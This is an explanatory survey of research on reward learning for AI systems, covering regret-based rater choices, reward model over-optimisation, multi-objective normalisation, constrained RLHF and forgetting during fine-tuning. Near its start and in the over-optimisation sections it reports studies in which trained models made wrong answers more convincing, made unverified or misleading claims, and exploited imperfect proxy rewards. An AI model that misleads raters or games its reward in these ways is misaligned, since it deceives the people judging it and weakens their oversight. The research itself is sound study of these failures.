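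Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately not given the passage, because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

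The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry. But the size of the effect probably depends on using a reward that couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so the figures aren't a reliable estimate of the effect in ordinary RLHF. This also isn't strictly neglect of a secondary objective, since correctness was the main objective.

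*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

### Choices based on regret

Even a rater who notices everything may not choose the way a reward model assumes. The standard formula assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, a shortfall called regret.

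Let V(s) be the best total obtainable from state s, and Q(s, a) the best total after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps of what each action gives up:

regret(A) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

If R(A) is the reward collected in clip A, the two accounts of how people choose are

- collected reward: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))
- regret: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

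When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip simplifies to V(start) − R(A) − V(end).

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game. If a vehicle starts five moves away, its best possible total is 45.

| Clip | Reward collected | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
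| A: two moves towards the destination | −2 | 47 | 0 |
| B: two moves away, with a coin on the second | −1 | 43 | 3 |

A person who compares collected rewards chooses B 73 per cent of the time, while one who compares regrets chooses A 95 per cent of the time, because the coin isn't worth the detour.

A reward model can reverse the value of a lesser goal, here the coin, if raters judge by regret but the model is fitted as if they judged by collected reward. If the model has the other rewards right and gives every coin the same value, it can match a 95 per cent preference for A only by valuing the coin at −3. A policy trained on that reward would make two extra moves to avoid a coin directly in its path. Clips with coins on the direct route could correct the mistake. A reward model that scores each move separately could also learn something close to regret itself, a case that *Learning Optimal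 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies.

Knox and colleagues collected choices from crowd workers in the delivery game. Regret predicted these choices better than collected reward did, and policies learned using regret also fitted people's preferences better. Yuan and colleagues had asked for a similar judgment when they told raters to mark down a robot that was about to fall. If the drone annotator judged this way too, that might partly explain why the annotator agreed with the shaped reward only 60.7 per cent of the time, even if the reward reflected the annotator's goals.

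A regret-based account of raters' choices can't recover a goal that raters can't see, such as limiting energy use, because they would have to know how much energy the best possible play uses. The account also matters less for today's language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) explains that most training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between accounts of how raters choose.

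The same researchers tried to make people's choices fit whichever account a reward model assumes. Training people worked well within one game, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up where they had to apply it to a new game, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in only some cases.

### Asking about each goal separately

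A developer who worries about accuracy can ask raters about it directly, which records their view of it even if they would have ignored it in an overall choice. Asking can also change the overall judgment. When Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers check for errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked almost every type of error more closely. But a checklist draws raters' attention only to the goals on it, and developers may not think to list every goal that matters.

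Raters also have trouble judging each criterion separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. Raters still marked it down for both, which suggests that disliking an answer overall affects their ratings of its accuracy. The crowd workers who overlooked most factual errors did so even though they had been told to check specifically for them.

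Separate ratings also cost more. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of answers for overall scores and £0.60 for error checks. Experts cost far more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle images, used expert raters at $250 an hour to judge correctness and preference separately. Even these experts found it hard to agree until they were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which makes the labels more consistent but less likely to record small mistakes.

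Software can do some of the checking. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with fact-checking tools agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. But agreement also depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o's agreement without the tools rose from 63 to 78 per cent when the researchers changed the prompt and the way they extracted its verdict.

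Even accurate separate ratings don't determine how much each goal should count. To train a policy on a single reward, a developer still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up to avoid one factual error. This means choosing weights, as engineers do when they design a shaped reward.

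## Language models trained on several goals at once

A language model can lose a secondary goal during training even if raters judged that goal carefully and the reward includes it. Training may optimize an imperfect reward so far that quality falls, or a gain on one goal may hide a loss on another when developers add the rewards together. Researchers first measured the fall in quality with a single reward.

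### Pushing one reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

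They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

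More labels and larger reward models improved gold scores, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. (In Pan and colleagues' experiments with hand-written proxies, larger networks often did more harm.) The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

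Random error in the proxy doesn't easily explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, but the average gold score still rises half as much as the average proxy score. A fall in the gold score therefore suggests another kind of error, such as a proxy that rewards a feature the gold model penalizes.

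Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods, such as DPO, that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own scaling law, which accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But a gold score is a single number, so none of these curves shows which quality of the answers got worse.

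### Combined rewards and their limits

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied rewards with several parts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers averaged several other measures of the quality and variety of the wording as a stand-in for human judgment.

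Moskovitz and colleagues first trained separate models on each of two rewards, METEOR and intent. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results, with the two rewards as horizontal axes and the evaluation score as height. The surface peaked at different METEOR and intent values from the two separate proxy points.

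A developer therefore can't find a safe limit for each reward separately and assume the limits hold when training on both. The rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the best joint point is a prediction from the fitted surface that no training run reached. This is also another case of over-optimisation without human feedback, since METEOR is a formula and the intent score comes from a text classifier.

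### Variety

Variety is easy to lose because it is a property of many answers taken together, and a rater who compares two answers to one prompt cannot record a preference for it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), reported that RLHF helped models generalise to new inputs but made their output less varied than SFT did. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes good performance on new prompts alongside output concentrated on a few likely answers.

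The KL-penalised objective helps explain the loss. The policy that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer that answer 62 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the best policy gives the two answers in the same proportion, 62 to 38. With β = 0.1, it gives the preferred answer 99.3 per cent of the time, even though raters prefer it only mildly and the reward model is accurate. Training usually stops short of the best policy but moves towards it.

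The same calculation applies to a hand-written reward with the same scores. Kirk and colleagues' comparison with SFT therefore doesn't show that learning from human feedback reduces variety more than a hand-written reward would. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) directly trains for both goals together.

### How a small goal disappears in a total

In a weighted sum, a large gain in helpfulness can cover a loss of accuracy, just as extra speed can cover wasted motor effort in a robot's reward. Normalisation can remove more information. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

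advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the invented group below, an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within a length limit.

| Answer | Correct | Within limit | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
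| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

With advantages based on the total, the only correct answer gets no more encouragement than the two short, wrong ones. The last column follows the method that NVIDIA researchers propose in *GDPO*, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. For correctness, A gets 1.5 and the others get −0.5. For length, B and C get 0.87 and the others get −0.87. Adding the two gives A the highest advantage. (The full method also rescales the results across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order.)

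*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers scored on two goals. If one answer meets neither goal, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, whether the other answer meets one goal or both. Normalising each goal's reward separately changes these to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer meets both.

The researchers also give an example with three answers, two that meet only the first goal and one that meets only the second. They state that normalising the reward for each goal separately gives non-zero advantages, but under their formula the two normalised rewards cancel and every answer gets an advantage of zero.

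If the developer values correctness and brevity equally, answers A and B in the table are equally good. Separate normalisation favours A only because correct answers were rarer than short ones in this group. A goal that nearly every answer meets also gains influence, because normalisation widens the gap between a rare failure and the other answers. In a group of 16, a single answer that breaks the length limit scores 4 units below the rest on that reward after normalisation, compared with about 1.9 if half the answers break it. The method thus keeps a small goal from losing its influence, but it also changes how much each goal counts.

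### An easy goal can displace a hard one

Liu and colleagues tested separate normalisation on mathematics problems, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the American competition AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
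| Rewards normalised together | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length rewarded only if correct, together | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length rewarded only if correct, separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the simple length reward, the model almost perfectly met the minor goal of staying short but did worse on the main goal of answering correctly. Staying short is easier than solving a competition problem. In the training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first.

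Lowering the weight on length did little to correct this. At a weight of 0.75 or 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct was more effective, as the model could no longer earn points with short, wrong answers. Combined with separate normalisation, this change gave better accuracy than the original model and far fewer overlong answers. However, the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3 percentage points is about one problem.

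Liu and colleagues measured neglect in a more controlled way, using programming problems. They trained one policy to pass tests and keep its answers short, and another with an extra reward for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests problems, both passed about 66 per cent of test cases, but 13.2 per cent of the first policy's programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 2.5 per cent of the second's. On three other problem sets, the extra reward lowered this failure rate by 4 to 8 points but also lowered the pass rate by up to 3 points. The first policy thus neglected a secondary goal that its hand-written reward left out, and adding a reward for that goal largely fixed the problem on CodeContests.

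The choice of normalisation can determine whether a policy learns a secondary goal at all. In a third task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools and to put its output in a required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format in 76 per cent of cases when trained with GRPO and in 81 per cent with separate normalisation. With a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, the figure was 0 per cent, although the model's accuracy in calling tools was only about a point lower than with GRPO.

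### Constraints with adjustable multipliers

To hold a secondary goal within a limit, developers can adjust its penalty during training. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusts the balance between the two during training. Methods of this kind typically maximise

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

where λ, the multiplier, rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent harmful answers, λ is 1, and λ changes by 0.1 for each percentage point of difference. If 12 per cent of answers are harmful, λ becomes 1.7. If the rate then falls to 8 per cent, λ becomes 2.0, and if it falls to 3 per cent, λ drops to 1.8. The penalty keeps growing until the policy responds, so a large gain in helpfulness can't permanently pay for a breach.

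The multipliers in a constrained objective must be adjusted during training for the limit to have any effect. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a constrained objective but keeps its multipliers fixed, and its derivation shows that this reduces the objective to an ordinary weighted sum. With a fixed multiplier λ, the term λ × limit is a constant that no policy can change, which leaves only helpfulness minus λ times harm to optimize.

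Moskovitz and colleagues used adjustable multipliers to stop each reward at its proxy point. One version keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach at least its target. Once a reward reaches its target, its multiplier can fall to zero, but the reward may still drift higher as training raises the others. Another version requires each reward to equal its target, so the multiplier can turn negative and push an excessive reward back down. They report that constraints improved evaluation scores, but they needed repeated access to the evaluation score to find the targets, either over several training runs or through a search during a single run. With human judges, that would mean collecting new ratings throughout.

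Multipliers can also adjust too late. Agnihotri notes that methods using them often enforce constraints weakly or let the penalty swing between too high and too low.

### Separate scores for each attribute

A reward model can give separate scores for qualities such as correctness, coherence and length instead of one overall score. In principle, a policy then has to do well on all of them. But detailed ratings are harder to collect than simple choices, so models that predict them often have less data and make more mistakes.

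In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of score together in a reward model with one shared network and two output layers. One layer learns from people's choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns to predict attribute ratings by minimising the squared error. The two layers can learn from different examples.

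They then optimised a model with 2 billion parameters against several reward models, using prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A larger reward model supplied the gold scores. Averaging the scores of two separately trained reward models, one for choices and one for attributes, helped in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the choice-based model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training did better than either approach in both settings. The joint model's choice-based score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the benefit came mostly from what the shared network had learned. ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality only from length, failed to prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

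The gold scores measured only overall quality, and the accompanying theorem has a similar gap. Under certain assumptions about the data, it guarantees that

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high preference score thus puts a floor under the average. Accuracy could still fall if coherence or helpfulness rose enough to compensate, just as in a weighted sum, and a large ε would make the guarantee weak.

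### One policy for many weights

Developers can also wait to choose the weights until the model is in use. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trained a single model to follow them. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gave a plain list if all the weight was on helpfulness. It added advice about local laws and licences if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

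Training has to cover the whole range of weights on the goals, and some combinations are harder to learn than others. In tests of three fixed ways of sampling weights, concentrating on balanced combinations worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the sampling during training. It repeatedly checks which weights lead to the lowest weighted rewards, then samples similar weights more often.

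The table shows each method's weighted reward at the weights where it performs worst, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups, the strongest alternative on this measure, trains several models and combines their parameters.

| Pair of goals | MAESTRO | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.28 | −0.18 |

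MAESTRO was clearly better on the first two pairs and slightly worse on the third, where the two goals hardly conflict. Training it took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for eleven separate models, each with fixed weights.

A low weighted reward doesn't necessarily mean neglect, because some combinations of goals may be hard for any policy. A fairer measure would subtract each result from the best score attainable with those weights. The results also depend on how well the scorers measure each goal. The "humour" score, for example, comes from a classifier that gives higher scores to brief, casual replies. When Lee and colleagues scored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but no people judged the answers.

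### Hand-written terms beside a learned reward

Some secondary goals are simple enough to write down as rules. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for language consistency, based on the share of words in the target language. The company added it because the model mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. According to Liu and colleagues, the later DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses a language-consistency reward, along with length penalties and rewards for correct results.

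OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) applies written rules to goals that a simple formula can't measure, such as refusing a request without being judgmental. A language model checks whether an answer follows each rule, and the results become part of the reward. Developers can change a rule without collecting new human choices, but the grading model can still make mistakes.

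Adding a hand-written term to a reward doesn't fix flaws in the rest of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

No study in this literature seems to make a controlled comparison between a learned reward term and a hand-written one for the same secondary goal. OpenAI's study comes close, because it compares rule-based rewards with a baseline trained on human feedback and reports that the rule-based rewards balance safety and usefulness better. But the two also differ in their data and in who judges the answers, not only in whether the rules are written down. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses hand-written features such as length,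 repetition and relevance to imitate a learned reward model, so it compares overall rewards rather than terms for one secondary goal.

Answer length would suit a proper test because a program can measure it exactly. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same main reward, one with a length penalty set by a formula and the other with a penalty learned from people's judgments of conciseness. They could then compare the lengths of the copies' answers at the same level of accuracy.

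## Why fine-tuning erases earlier skills

A policy can lose a skill even when its new reward is accurate, because the same weights produce both its old and new behaviour. Training changes those weights to improve results in the situations it covers, and nothing corrects the side effects in other situations.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can erase an earlier skill. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the situation, and both weights start at 1. The old task has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and the model correctly outputs 2. The new task has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and needs an output of 3, but the model outputs 1. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3, which also raises the output on the old task to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but x₂ is 0 in every new example, so training never changes w₂. Mixing in examples of the old task would let training adjust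 w₂ too. OpenAI used the same idea when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty computed on the new task's prompts protects the old task only indirectly, because it usually limits how much the shared weights change. If a penalty stopped w₁ at 2, the old output would be 3 instead of 4. The old skill would still be damaged, and the model would have learned only half of the new one.

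Real networks have so many weights that they can usually learn a new task in many ways, some of which disturb old skills much less than others.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argued that reinforcement learning tends to find less disruptive solutions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation.

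The researchers compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts for each task. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer. They tested the language models' older skills on six public benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. The older skills they tested in the robot were opening and closing drawers.

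A run that learns more of the new task may also forget more, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement learning run would be unfair. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models with different settings and found the best old-skill score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-skill scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in old skills. In chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

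To look for the cause, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognise clothing in pictures and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. On the digit task, it could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many different policies were equally correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

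Forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved the network's answers on the digit task, as measured by KL divergence. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. Measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

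Further tests suggest that which answers a model is trained on matters more than which algorithm is used. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier skills.

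On the chemistry task, they also separated two features of reinforcement learning: it trains on the policy's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Training only on the policy's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout, worked much like full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to a fixed set of outside examples gave results like those of SFT. On-policy training was therefore the feature that kept forgetting low.

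The researchers say they can't yet explain why a shift on the new task predicts damage to other skills. In the digit experiment, though, the training steps that moved the policy furthest also tended to push the weights in a direction that harmed clothing recognition, which fits the interference account.

### The nearest correct policy

A small calculation shows why on-policy training can stay close to its starting point. Suppose the base policy gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 0.6. Keeping only the correct answers the policy produces leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0.25, because A was three times as likely to begin with. If p is the base policy and q the new one, the shift is

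KL(q‖p) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92 nats

SFT on examples that all use answer B raises B's probability from 0.1 to 1, a shift of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Both policies are always right, but the SFT policy has moved much further.

No policy that is always right can move less than 0.92 nats. Let S be the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability under the base policy, and p_S the base policy after discarding the wrong answers. For any q that is always right,

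KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S)

The base policy determines the last term, which is 0.92 here. The first term is zero only if q keeps A and B in their original proportions.

The theorem in *RL's Razor* extends this from one round of filtering to a whole training run. Each step finds the always-correct distribution nearest to the current policy, then moves to the nearest policy the model can represent. Repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting point.

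The proof assumes a finite set of answers, an all-or-nothing reward, and an exponential family of policies that includes an always-correct one. It also assumes that the errors made along the way add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, while an always-correct policy gives wrong answers none. The theorem therefore makes most sense as describing a limit that training approaches.

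The example and the theorem use KL(new‖base), which averages over the new policy's answers, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. The forgetting curves use the other direction of the KL divergence, KL(base‖new), which averages over the base policy's answers. In that direction both shifts in the example are infinite, because the new policies never give the wrong answer, which the base policy gave 60 per cent of the time. If both new policies still gave the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the one trained on B also gave A 1 per cent of the time, the shifts would be 2.09 and 3.25 nats, in the same order as before. In the digit experiment, KL(new‖base) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(base‖new), explaining 93 per cent of the variation.

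### Training on a model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU test) or Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward was again 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each cell in the table shows the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

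| Model and new task | SFT | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

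Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the results much the same, except when Llama models were trained on instructions, so the penalty wasn't the reason GRPO forgot little. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, losing at most 7.7 points.

Training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model didn't prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question, discarded the wrong ones and ran SFT on the rest. After training on general knowledge this way, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. In theory, this filtering requires the smallest possible shift, but the model's KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so it had moved much further than necessary. Repeated training on the same few samples probably made those particular answers more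 likely instead of keeping the original proportions. Sampling fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none.

Across their runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. That figure pools tasks with very different ranges of KL divergence, which reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 49 on general knowledge. Even within a single task, though, KL divergence sometimes failed to predict forgetting. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, SFT on outside answers produced a larger KL divergence than SFT on the model's own answers, but less forgetting.

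Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT depends on the shape of the policy's distribution. SFT draws its examples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning draws them from the policy, a difference that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains as two directions of KL divergence. When the policy had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while SFT took probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning began to forget as well when the new target was far from where the policy started. When the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. This fits the usual intuition that SFT spreads probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning concentrates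 on one peak and should therefore forget more.

### Challenges from later work

The gap between the methods may partly reflect how researchers tune SFT. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) chose settings based on performance on old skills as well as the new task. When a Qwen model learned to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 points, equal to one of the 97 test examples, but preserved 9.27 more points on old skills. They also retested the case where Chen and colleagues had seen the largest loss, the Llama 8B model trained on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially none of the old skills.

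Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a test with the model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, so careful tuning may not always be enough. This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results over a range of settings, though an even lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap it found. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared SFT with a different on-policy method, self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. This method was less sensitive to its settings but could also cause severe forgetting. An audit of released models also found similar amounts of forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning.

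Careful tuning takes extra work because a developer has to test old skills to find the gentler settings, and a skill that nobody tests can still disappear.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the SFT data that cause forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of it to words in the example answers that differ from what the model confidently predicts. Leaving those words out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear classifier that even entirely correct examples can cause forgetting, because they also teach their writer's style.

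*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) strengthens only the demonstrated ones. But one of its SFT models scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test outside the training task, than the models trained with reinforcement learning. That SFT model learned from examples written by a related model. The same examples suited a model from another family less well, and it forgot much more.

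*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if a model is a mixture of an old part and a new part, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old part to zero, because probability left on the old part doesn't help fit the training examples. However, this mixture doesn't include prompts. A language model can answer new prompts in a new way and old prompts in the old way, so learning the new data doesn't force it to lose the old behavior.

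The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. They measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one, so the two results don't directly conflict. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

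### Skills that an agent can't practise yet

In on-policy training for games and robot control, the policy's actions determine which situations the agent meets, so an agent that can't yet get past the first level gets no practice on the later ones. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can lose its skills for the later parts of a task before it reaches those parts.

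Wołczyk and colleagues took an agent that had learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards and trained it on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level.

A simulated robot arm could already pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, but its new task required it to first hammer in a nail and push another object. While it practised those first two stages, it forgot how to do the two it already knew. Ordinary fine-tuning ended up no better than training from scratch.

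Two KL penalties gave very different results, although both compare the new policy with the original one. Kickstarting averages the divergence over the situations that the current policy visits, while behavioural cloning, as used here, averages it over stored situations from the original training. With behavioural cloning, the robot completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time. Kickstarting failed completely on the robot task and in Montezuma's Revenge. It held the agent to its original behaviour in the early stages, where that behaviour was poor, and did nothing directly to preserve skills in the later ones.

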